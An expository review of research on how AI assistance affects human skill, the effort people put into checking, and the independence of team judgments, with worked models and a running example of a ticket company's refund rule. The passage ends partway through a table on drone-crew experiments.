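rate of change in S = κ · [M(1 − u) − S]

Here κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill stops changing when S equals M(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill. Output consists of what the worker produces without help, (1 − u)S, plus the contribution of the AI:

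contribution of AI = (α + βS − γu) · u

The parameter α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β is what it adds through the user's judgment. The γ term represents the declining value of each additional use of AI, which occurs because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

A manager then picks the level of AI use that maximizes total output over time, discounting future output. With the values from one of Caosun and Aral's charts (β, γ and M equal to 1, κ equal to 0.3, and a discount rate of 10 percent) and α set to 1, the best choice is to use AI at an intensity of 12.5 percent. Output first jumps by about 11 percent, but then skill declines by an eighth and output settles about 1.6 percent below its level without AI. If the rates are per year, output takes about seven years to fall below its old level, which is why a manager who foresees everything still adopts the tool. With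 a discount rate of 30 percent, the manager uses twice as much AI, and output first rises by 19 percent and then settles 6 percent below the old level.

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves a worker worse off overall than having no AI. This can happen because the manager is less patient than the worker, or because the manager ignores some of the value of the worker's skill, which could include the ability to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, a manager who judges a programmer by the number of changes he ships has no reason to value his ability to notice errors in other people's work.

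A better AI can remove the loss in output without preserving the worker's skill. If α is 1.5 instead of 1, with the 10 percent discount rate, long-run output is about 5 percent higher than without AI, but the manager chooses much heavier use of the AI and the worker's skill falls by more than a third. The worker, who has to notice when the AI is wrong, is then less able to do so.

When AI's value depends less on the user's expertise, workers in the model can diverge permanently. Experienced people reach their full potential, and less experienced people lose their skill altogether. A team might not notice this while its experts stay. Ruth would remain an excellent checker, but the company would have trouble when it needed to replace her.

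Anderson reaches similar advice in a different way, through work on technical debt with Geoffrey Parker and Burcu Tan that combined interviews and simulation. Technical debt refers to shortcuts that make programming easier now but harder later. According to Anderson's summary, published by Texas McCombs, the debt from AI-written code can wipe out much of the initial gain on long projects, particularly those that involve old code. AI helps inexperienced workers most at first, but they are the least able to spot the debt, so Anderson advises organizations with less experienced staff to rely on AI less.

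The weakest part of Caosun and Aral's model is its assumption that people learn nothing while using AI. A maintainer who reads an assistant's explanation and tests it may learn faster than one who struggles alone. Caosun and Aral cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which participants who delegated their coding tasks learned the least. Those who stayed mentally engaged did better, though still worse than people without AI. This supports the idea that people learn less when they use AI, but not the model's exact rule that half the practice leaves half the skill. Caosun and Aral also note that users may engage less with AI output as they grow used to it. This would make the losses larger, but their model leaves it out.

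### Can the machine hold the knowledge instead?

Other simulations give more reason for optimism about letting machines do some of the learning. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues simulated organizations in which people and machine-learning systems both add to what the organization knows. Machine learning reduced the need for people to explore new ideas, so a drop in human learning is not always a loss. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but under some conditions they helped less or did harm.

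Much depends on whether the machine's knowledge stays correct, which Gerlach and Don Lange study in *Fading Memories*. According to the University of Passau's description of the study, machine learning can preserve experience when employees retire, but it relies on past data and becomes outdated when the world changes. Companies then face a cycle of "use and repair." At the ticket company, a system trained on refunds before March would have handled Southbank correctly until the bank switched software. Someone would then have to notice the change before anyone could repair the system. A current assistant that can read the latest contracts has less of this problem, but only for changes that someone has written down.

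A model of a team could represent this by tracking the quality of stored knowledge separately from its quantity. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) does so for online knowledge. Its five variables are human skill, the AI model's skill, the size of the archive, the quality of the archive and the demand for answers from AI. The distinction between quality and quantity also applies to a team of five, though the web is very different. An assistant could fill the ticket company's files with fluent descriptions of the refund rule that all call it a fraud check.

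*Generative AI and Organisational Collective Intelligence*, a conceptual paper, puts this worry in more general terms. It divides an organization's thinking into five layers: gathering information, interpreting it, reasoning together, acting, and remembering. Each layer depends on the ones below, so a weakness in gathering information can distort everything that follows. When outputs look coherent but rest on too little evidence, the paper calls the result "epistemic fragility."

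The paper's example is an invented financial advisory firm. Junior analysts read AI summaries and consult the original sources less, so they miss regional details. Weekly meetings start from an AI draft, and minority views fade. Teams then choose among options the AI listed, nobody takes full responsibility for the resulting plan, and the firm accumulates documents that barely record the reasons for its decisions. In the same scenario, teams that ask the AI for conflicting analyses reason better. The scenario is plausible, but the paper offers its framework as a diagnostic aid, not a prediction. Its claim about fragility is also hard to test, because by its definition a fragile firm need not make any immediate errors, so an absence of errors doesn't distinguish a fragile firm from a well-run one.

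The checking formula makes part of the argument measurable. Suppose that two analysts each miss 20 percent of problems, independently, so 4 percent of problems get past both. Then both start reading the same AI summary. Each now misses only 15 percent, but the correlation between their misses rises to 0.5. Almost 9 percent of problems now get past both analysts, more than twice as many as before, even though testing either analyst alone would show improvement.

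At that correlation, the summary would have to cut each analyst's miss rate to about 7 percent for the pair to do as well as before. A strong model may well manage this for problems that appear somewhere in the documents. It is much less likely to do so for problems like the refund rule, where only one person knew the deciding fact and it wasn't in the documents.

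## Experiments on checking twice, with a human or a machine partner

A second checker adds little if people check less carefully because someone else is checking too. For more than a decade, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have measured how much this happens when people share the job with another person or, more recently, a robot.

### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Each person ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and watched an automated system that controlled the reaction chambers. The system announced what was happening in a chamber, such as a high temperature, and what it was about to do. Participants had to open two raw readings to check an announcement, and they had 144 chances to do so. Some worked alone.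 Others were told that a partner behind a partition was watching the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 announcements on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked as hard as a lone participant and picked their announcements independently, they would have covered about 137, so their reduced effort eliminated about half of the coverage a second person could have added. The pair's advantage was also mostly gone after the first eight minutes, because lone participants checked slightly more as time went on and people with partners checked slightly less.

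This experiment measured checking but not error catching, because the system never failed. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had included surprise failures in a similar test with 46 people, and those with a partner were more likely to miss them. In Cymek (2018), *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's.

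A 25 percent drop in each person's catch rate would not quite cancel the benefit of a second person on its own. Suppose a person working alone catches 80 percent of failures and each member of a pair catches 60 percent. If the partners' misses are unrelated, the pair still catches 84 percent. By the checking formula, the pair loses this advantage once their misses have a small correlation of about 0.17. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15 percent. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still beat one person, but larger crews eventually do worse than one.

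The 2018 experiments also included people who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance afterward. Each checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than one person. Expecting individual feedback had also reduced the loss in the 2013 test. Since the feedback was due only after the session, the improvement must have come from expecting it, not from learning from it.

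### One person checking after another

At the ticket company, a reviewer reads Dov's code after he has tested it, so the two checks happen in sequence. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) studied this arrangement with a routine error-checking task. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that people in that study spent less time and missed more errors when they checked after a highly reliable checker, but not after a less reliable one.

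A check is blinded if the second person cannot see what the first person found. Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded checks in 2022, again with participants who had other tasks at the same time. Neither person reduced their effort when checks were blinded, but in nonblinded checks, people who followed a nearly faultless partner checked much less and did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than participants working alone.

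Cymek's 2024 study removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E among similar-looking Fs and visual noise. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. The images stayed blurred except where the mouse pointed, so Cymek could record how much of each image people examined and for how long. A colored frame put them under mild time pressure.

The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the nonblinded one had 57. In the nonblinded experiment, people in second position saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to cover every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter.

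| | Alone | Checking first | Checking second | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found, of 9 per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Nonblinded: targets found, of 9 in the last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Nonblinded: false alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Cymek had predicted social loafing in both experiments but found it in neither. No group of individuals found significantly fewer targets than people working alone. In the nonblinded experiment, people checking second spent about a fifth less time on each image than people checking first, but not significantly less than lone participants. People checking first expected a partner to see their marks and seem to have worked harder than they would have alone, which accounts for much of the gap.

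Pairs clearly did better than individuals. With blinded checks, they found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for one person. The two partners' misses were almost unrelated. If they had been completely unrelated, pairs would have found about 6.5 of the 9 targets, given how many each partner found, and they actually found 6.4. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for one person.

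However, Cymek formed these pairs in the analysis, by adding up the finds of people who never exchanged results. This matters only for nonblinded checks. A real partner would have left about four correct marks in the last quarter, but the people checking second saw none. Seeing four correct marks might make someone less inclined to look for the other five targets, and the experiment could not test this.

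Cymek suggests that people loafed in the 2022 study but not the 2024 one because they had other tasks competing for their attention then. The two studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible guess. People also seem to respond more to what they see of their partner's work than to the partner's reputation. In an experiment by Bertovic that Cymek describes, people who were told their partner was highly experienced found as many flaws in a copper part as people who weren't told this. The partner caught only 66 percent of the flaws, and participants could see that many remained.

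A reviewer at the ticket company would be in much the same position as the people who loafed in the 2022 experiment. He has his own work waiting, he can see that an AI assistant has already approved Dov's change, and in his experience the assistant is nearly always right.

### A robot that missed five defects

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a machine as the first checker. Its 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images contained 96 defects. About half of the participants worked alone, while the others checked after Panda, an industrial robot arm that supposedly put red marks around the defects it found. Everyone first watched Panda move from board to board with a webcam in its gripper, but it didn't actually inspect the boards. The researchers had prepared the marks.

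The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, it left five of the 24 defects unmarked, for a total of 91 marked out of 96, or 94.8 percent. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people following the robot found 3.3.

The two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered about nine tenths of each image and took about 19 seconds per image at the start and 11 by the end. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think that people following the robot looked at the defects they missed without taking them in. They cite a similar finding about pilots, most of whom looked at the flight mode display but didn't notice that the wrong mode was active. If they are right, the ticket company could not detect the problem by recording how long reviewers spend on a change or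 how many files they open.

The robot still made the inspection much better overall. It marked 91 of the 96 defects and the person found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so the team caught about 94, assuming that nobody deleted a correct mark. Participants working alone caught about 80 percent of the defects over the whole session, or 77. They caught 84 percent of the five that the robot missed, and extrapolating that rate to all 96 gives about 81. A factory with the robot would therefore let through about two defects where a lone inspector would let through 15 to 19.

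If people following the robot had been as attentive as people working alone, the team would have caught about 95 of the 96 defects. Their lower attention meant the team missed only about one more defect, though this doubled the number missed by both the robot and the person. At these rates, the robot would have to miss about half of all defects before the team did worse than a person working alone.

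The results are less reassuring for defects the robot cannot recognize. People checking after the robot caught 66 percent of the defects it missed. If a new supplier's boards had a fault that the robot never marked, about a third of those faults would get through, compared with about a sixth if people worked alone. The factory's overall error rate could stay excellent while this happened.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps its cause:

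- The reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, which only looks for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .06 or .07, just short of the usual standard for significance.
- Students signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed from the start.
- People following the robot went through 240 images without a single unmarked defect to find, while people working alone had 72. People tend to miss things they rarely find, even when no partner is involved.

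Because of the last problem, the experiment cannot distinguish social loafing from the effect of having had nothing to find. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. They did equally well in each case, but those working with the robot tended to report less effort.

### Two-person crews and a faulty aid

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. In the experiment, 144 students flew a simulated plane, either alone or in crews of two. An automated aid announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that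 their gauges and map were always right.

Crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two crew members had each missed events independently at that rate, the crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

Social loafing is one possible reason, but Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka's team did not measure how much each person monitored the instruments. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. Either of these conditions could have weakened the second check even if both people were trying hard.

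The experiment also varied what participants learned about the aid beforehand. Some heard that they could verify its instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify, but first learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. This group followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for people who heard they could verify and 3.3 for those who heard only that they must. The difference between "could" and "must" was not significant, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction had no effect.

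None of this training reduced the number of missed events, probably because people had nothing to remind them to look for an event that nobody announced, whereas a wrong instruction gave them something to check. Likewise, telling the maintainers to verify the assistant's answers would not have led anyone to ask about Southbank.

In another experiment in the same report, 80 students flew with or without the aid. As in the robot study, those with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events compared with 84. But on average they missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2.

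### Small groups and rare failures

The later Berlin experiments had about 20 people in each group, enough to detect only large differences. The null results of 2024 therefore don't rule out a moderate amount of loafing. The positive results should also be treated with caution, because an observed difference has to be large to reach significance in a small sample.

Nearly all participants were students or other volunteers from university pools, working for an hour or two on a task they had just learned. Professionals might be more careful because they know the harm a missed error can do, but they also work long shifts without an experimenter nearby. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers expect motivation to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek says testing this will require skilled workers in real workplaces.

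Real failures are also much rarer than planted ones. A tenth of the images in the 2024 study contained a target, whereas screening finds three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. The robot made no mistakes for about an hour and then missed five defects in the last quarter. People would have far less reason to keep looking if a machine made one serious mistake in several thousand cases, and an experiment would need months or many participants to measure whether they still looked.

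Some users of AI agents described this kind of drift in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), saying that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. People could stay involved while noticing only whether the output looked plausible or the application ran. One participant recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." Because these accounts are recollections, they include only the lapses that participants eventually noticed.

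Working with an AI does not always make people lazier. In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (2026), Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks gave seven groups of four a chatbot for a brainstorming task. Some participants left the work to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas. In *Idle Minds*, a 2025 series of experiments, the AI's effect on loafing depended on how strongly people perceived its presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. But brainstorming is a poor test of checking, because a brainstorming group can always use another idea, while a reviewer who trusts the assistant may see nothing left to do.

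### What restores effort

Among the remedies, individual feedback has the best support, from the 2013 and 2018 experiments. Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline-style accountability on experienced pilots in a flight simulator and found that it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

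Feeling responsible is probably not enough to make people catch errors. The students who followed the robot felt responsible and still missed more defects. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people took more responsibility for a moral failure when their partner was an AI (average rating 48) than when it was a human (41). This is evidence against the idea that people blame the machine and stop caring, but it doesn't show that they check its work.

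*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested reminders on people who used an AI system to choose among job applicants. They verified more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. The effect of the error warning fits Skitka's finding that people followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied less on a system after seeing it fail during training.

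Hiding the first result seems to have prevented loafing in the 2022 study but made little difference to how well pairs did in the 2024 study. It can also remove a benefit, because people in the 2024 study who saw their partner's marks raised fewer false alarms than people working alone. In these experiments, the hidden results always came from a person, not a machine. The equivalent at the ticket company would be for the reviewer to read Dov's change before opening the AI's comments, which would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

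Individual feedback is also hard to give in practice, since a company can score its reviewers only if it knows which errors they missed. Cymek describes how airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, which gives screeners something to find and helps them detect the rare real threats. The ticket company could create known errors in the same way by slipping a few bugs into the changes its assistant has approved, provided that someone removes them before the code goes live.

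## Experiments on AI advice and the loss of independent judgment

People who consult the same AI can all miss the same error, even if each of them checks carefully. To study this, researchers give many people the same adviser and then combine their answers.

### Why different mistakes help a group

If each member of a group has a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and members make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five people is right 84 percent of the time and a vote of 21 is right 97 percent. The vote of 21 is wrong only when at least 11 members get the same question wrong, which rarely happens.

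Suppose the whole group starts consulting one AI, which is right 80 percent of the time. Each person then answers correctly 90 percent of the time when the AI is right and 45 percent of the time when it is wrong.

| People voting | Right without advice | Right with shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 81% |
| 3 | 78% | 86% |
| 5 | 84% | 87% |
| 11 | 92% | 87% |
| 21 | 97% | 86% |

With these invented numbers, the AI's advice makes each individual more accurate but makes a large group's majority vote less accurate. Most people follow the AI when it is wrong, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely in those cases. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the AI's 80 percent instead of 100 percent. Real groups gain less from voting than the middle column suggests, because some questions mislead nearly everybody.

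A team of five still does slightly better overall with the AI. But on the questions the AI gets wrong, the team is right only 41 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent without advice.

### One adviser for everyone

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that looked for this effect. The Borgs of the title are cyborgs who perform well but have no individuality. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) reuses the data and describes the setup.

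In August 2019, 458 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sorted the same 100 photographs. For each one they chose among ten classes, such as similar breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures per class. They earned five cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. One group of 146 worked without advice, a second group of 160 saw the class an AI rated most likely, and the remaining 152 saw both that class and the AI's certainty rating on a four-step scale.

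The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier that got 77 of the 100 images right. It was among the best of its time, but it could only name a class, without giving reasons. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when people share an adviser than of how good today's AI advice is.

In this task, a person's unique human knowledge is their correct answers on the 23 images that the AI misclassified. With advice, people tended to get more images right overall but fewer of those 23, and their choices converged.

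The confidence ratings that Taudien and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much AI advice improved individual accuracy. Without advice, people's average confidence on a scale from 1 to 4 was 2.96 when they were wrong, 3.52 when they were right and 3.34 overall, which implies that about 68 percent of their answers were right. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for people who saw the AI's suggestion. They were slightly more accurate than the AI itself, so they did not follow its suggestions blindly.

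Fügener and colleagues then simulated groups of different sizes from the answers that individuals had already given. AI advice improved the accuracy of individuals but not of larger groups, and the simulated groups with AI were far less effective than those without it. The members of these groups never talked, so the simulation shows how correlated errors affect a combined answer but not how a team would handle them. In a real group, one person who recognized the breed might have explained how and changed the others' minds, or might have given in to a majority that agreed with the AI.

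The confidence ratings suggest discussion might not help much. Advice raised people's confidence by 0.26 points when they were wrong and only 0.11 when they were right. Taudien and colleagues point out that a very confident person can dominate a group discussion.

Showing the AI's certainty largely fixed this overconfidence, but it also made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, including correct ones, and restored little unique human knowledge. Personalized advice worked better for individuals and for every group size tested.

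Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, took personalization further by adapting it to crowd size. In their model, as a crowd grows, the harm from wrong advice increases relative to the benefit of correct advice, so a system should withhold more advice from larger crowds. A large crowd already gets most questions right unaided, so correct advice adds little. Adapting advice in this way made crowds more accurate in an image classification experiment. A team without such a system could get some of the benefit by having one reviewer work without the assistant.

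### When the adviser is a language model

Later experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *AI-augmented predictions*, forecasters who consulted an advanced assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group that used a weaker model, which gave no specific forecasting advice. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike and so reduced the benefit of combining them.

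One possible explanation is that people ask a chatbot different questions and get different answers, whereas everyone in the 2019 experiment saw the same label. If so, five maintainers who each ask an assistant their own questions may keep more of their independence than five who read the same automatic review.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, treats the problem as double counting of the AI's advice. Suppose 20 forecasters each move their estimate halfway toward the AI's number. The AI then makes up half of the group's average, and each person makes up 2.5 percent. That is too much weight for the AI unless it knows about as much as all 20 people together. The proposed correction requires people to write down a forecast before they see the AI's, then shifts the average of their final forecasts toward or away from the average of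 their first ones. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unaided crowd and the AI-assisted crowd.

However, people who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may still underuse what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested what happens when people can read a language model's reasoning. When people and the model had the same information, seeing the reasoning increased people's trust and made them modestly more accurate. When people also had information the model lacked (the "unique human knowledge" of the title), seeing the reasoning made them use that information less, even though they had to decide independently first and the researchers told them that the AI lacked key facts. Shortening the reasoning made no difference.

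At the ticket company, Dov remembers that Southbank changed its software in March. If the assistant explains clearly and sensibly why the refund rule covers only Northbank, he may stop thinking about Southbank, even if he knows the assistant can't read the bank contracts.

AI advice may also make people less likely to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Such admissions are useful in a team because colleagues then know to ask somebody else.

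### Whether different models make different mistakes

A team might use several AI models to keep its judgments diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different the models are by comparing the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced matching answers 13 and 33 percent of the time.

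A team can use disagreement between two models as a warning, since somebody notices when the models are wrong in different ways, but the same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this pattern, since two good models would agree on a correct answer marked as wrong. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's.

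They also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model and interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. With the language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this agreement may not all be error. Still, applicants had far fewer separate chances with 20 models than they would have had with 20 independent judges.

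Newer models have since replaced the ones that Kim and colleagues tested. More accurate models make fewer errors that they could share, but these results give no reason to expect the remaining errors to be more varied.

People and AI often make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases, with over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers simulated groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups, and the mixed groups did best. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes similar work on predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. Language models already beat experts at this task, but people could still improve the combined prediction if their errors differed from the AI's and both were more confident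 when they were right.

### What advice does for one person

Whether a person adds anything to a better AI also depends on how they work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

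When people alone did better than the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. For example, in one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. On birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with help.

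Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and a gain in tasks where people created something (+0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiment on revealed reasoning suggests a possible reason for the result on explanations, which could help people who know no more than the AI and hurt people who know more.

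The meta-analysis is now mainly a historical record, because its experiments ended before most current uses of language models began and, in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Experiments that told participants the right answer after each trial had better results than those that didn't, especially if the AI also explained its advice. However, the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, and teams at work may not get feedback so quickly. A payments team, for example, may wait years to learn that it approved a bad change.

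### Judging separately and comparing afterward

Another way to combine people and AI is to keep them apart until both have answered. The hybrid confirmation tree does this in three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a majority vote of three people on six existing datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

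*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, compared the tree with AI advice using ten datasets with about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree did better than AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could identify barely better than chance.

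The researchers simulated the tree using answers from people who had worked without AI, so no second person knew that they were settling a dispute. The tree also takes more labor than advice does, because it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The researchers did not test whether spending that extra time on a second person with AI advice would have worked as well.

A simple model shows where the difference in accuracy comes from. Let h be the chance that a person judges a case correctly and a the chance that the AI does, and assume that all judgments are independent:

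accuracy of the tree = ha + h(1 − a) · h + (1 − h)a · h

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a) · (1 − F) + (1 − h)a · H

H is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it disagrees with them and is right, and F is how often they switch when it disagrees with them and is wrong. The two formulas differ only in how disagreements are settled. In the tree, a new person judges the case, whereas with advice the first person has to judge whether the AI's answer is better than their own.

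People could hardly tell good AI advice from bad, and they were too inclined to reject it. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they switched 20 percent of the time. Berger and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) from the general tendency to reject advice (c). The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, where 0 means no ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, where 0 means no tendency to accept or reject it. The signal detection model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

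The average results for disagreements work out roughly as follows:

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Right with the tree | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: 21 | 15 | 7 |
| AI was wrong: 13 | 6 | 10 |

The tree is more accurate overall because the AI is usually right when it disagrees with someone. But when the AI is wrong, the tree is about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than unaided people. The second person tends to struggle with the same cases as the AI, and sides with a wrong AI slightly more than half the time. A company that adopted the tree would therefore make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the AI's mistakes.

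People who got advice caught more of the AI's errors mostly because they were reluctant to change their own answers. They also rejected most of its correct advice when it disagreed with them. This protection could disappear if people come to trust better models and switch to the AI's answer more readily.

The tree's results also depended on the second person's skill. It did slightly worse than advice when that person was from the weakest third, but 6 to 17 points better when they were from the strongest third, depending on the first person's skill. At the ticket company, this would mean sending Ruth the changes on which a less experienced reviewer and the assistant disagree, though she would never see the ones they both wrongly approve.

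### When a better AI makes up for lost diversity

A sufficiently accurate AI can be worth more than a group's independent judgment. The tree's final answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. For a yes-or-no question, and with independent mistakes, the people therefore improve on the AI only if:

h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a

The left side is how often both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the right side is how often both are wrong and the AI is right. If each person is right 80 percent of the time, the AI does better alone once its accuracy passes about 94 percent. That threshold is about 84 percent if each person is right 70 percent of the time. It also falls when people make the same mistakes. If two people are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold drops from 94 to about 86 percent.

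Large groups are harder to outperform, but a strong model can do it. A majority vote among independent people who are each 70 percent accurate needs 17 voters to beat an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and most teams are much smaller. Shared advice will therefore usually improve a small team's decisions on tasks where current models far exceed the people using them, even if everyone ends up with the same opinion.

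These thresholds assume that the AI's average accuracy applies to the case at hand. An assistant could be right about 99 percent of the company's refund rules and still have no information about Southbank. In that case, the outcome depends on whether Dov still trusts his memory of March after reading the assistant's explanation.

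## Experiments that put a machine in the team

In most experiments on AI advice, the people who share an adviser never talk to each other. Other researchers have put a machine into groups whose members do talk and recorded what everyone says, which can show whether the machine changes what people tell one another. In the refund story, such a change would affect whether Ruth ever hears what Dov remembers about March.

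The oldest machines rarely gave information unless someone asked, while some recent ones write more than anyone else in the group.

### Drone crews with a machine as pilot

In the 2010s, Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues studied crews of three who flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. The navigator planned the route and had the speed and altitude limits for each point. The pilot flew the drone, and the photographer set the camera and judged the pictures. They communicated only by text chat, and each needed facts that only a colleague had. For a typical photo, the navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. The researchers counted how often crew members volunteered information and how often they asked for it.

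In one experiment, every crew's pilot was a human participant, but the researchers told some navigators and photographers that their pilot was a computer program. These crews photographed targets less efficiently than crews who knew that the pilot was a person. They planned less, made more suggestions, and sent messages in a more predictable pattern. They also liked the pilot more and found the work less demanding. Since every pilot was human, the belief alone must have changed how people communicated.

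The next experiment used a real program built on ACT-R, a system that simulates human thinking and predates large language models. People needed training to communicate with the program. Ten crews flew with it as pilot, ten with a novice human, and ten with a highly trained researcher.

| Pilot | Efficiency at targets | Recovery from unexpected problems | Exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|
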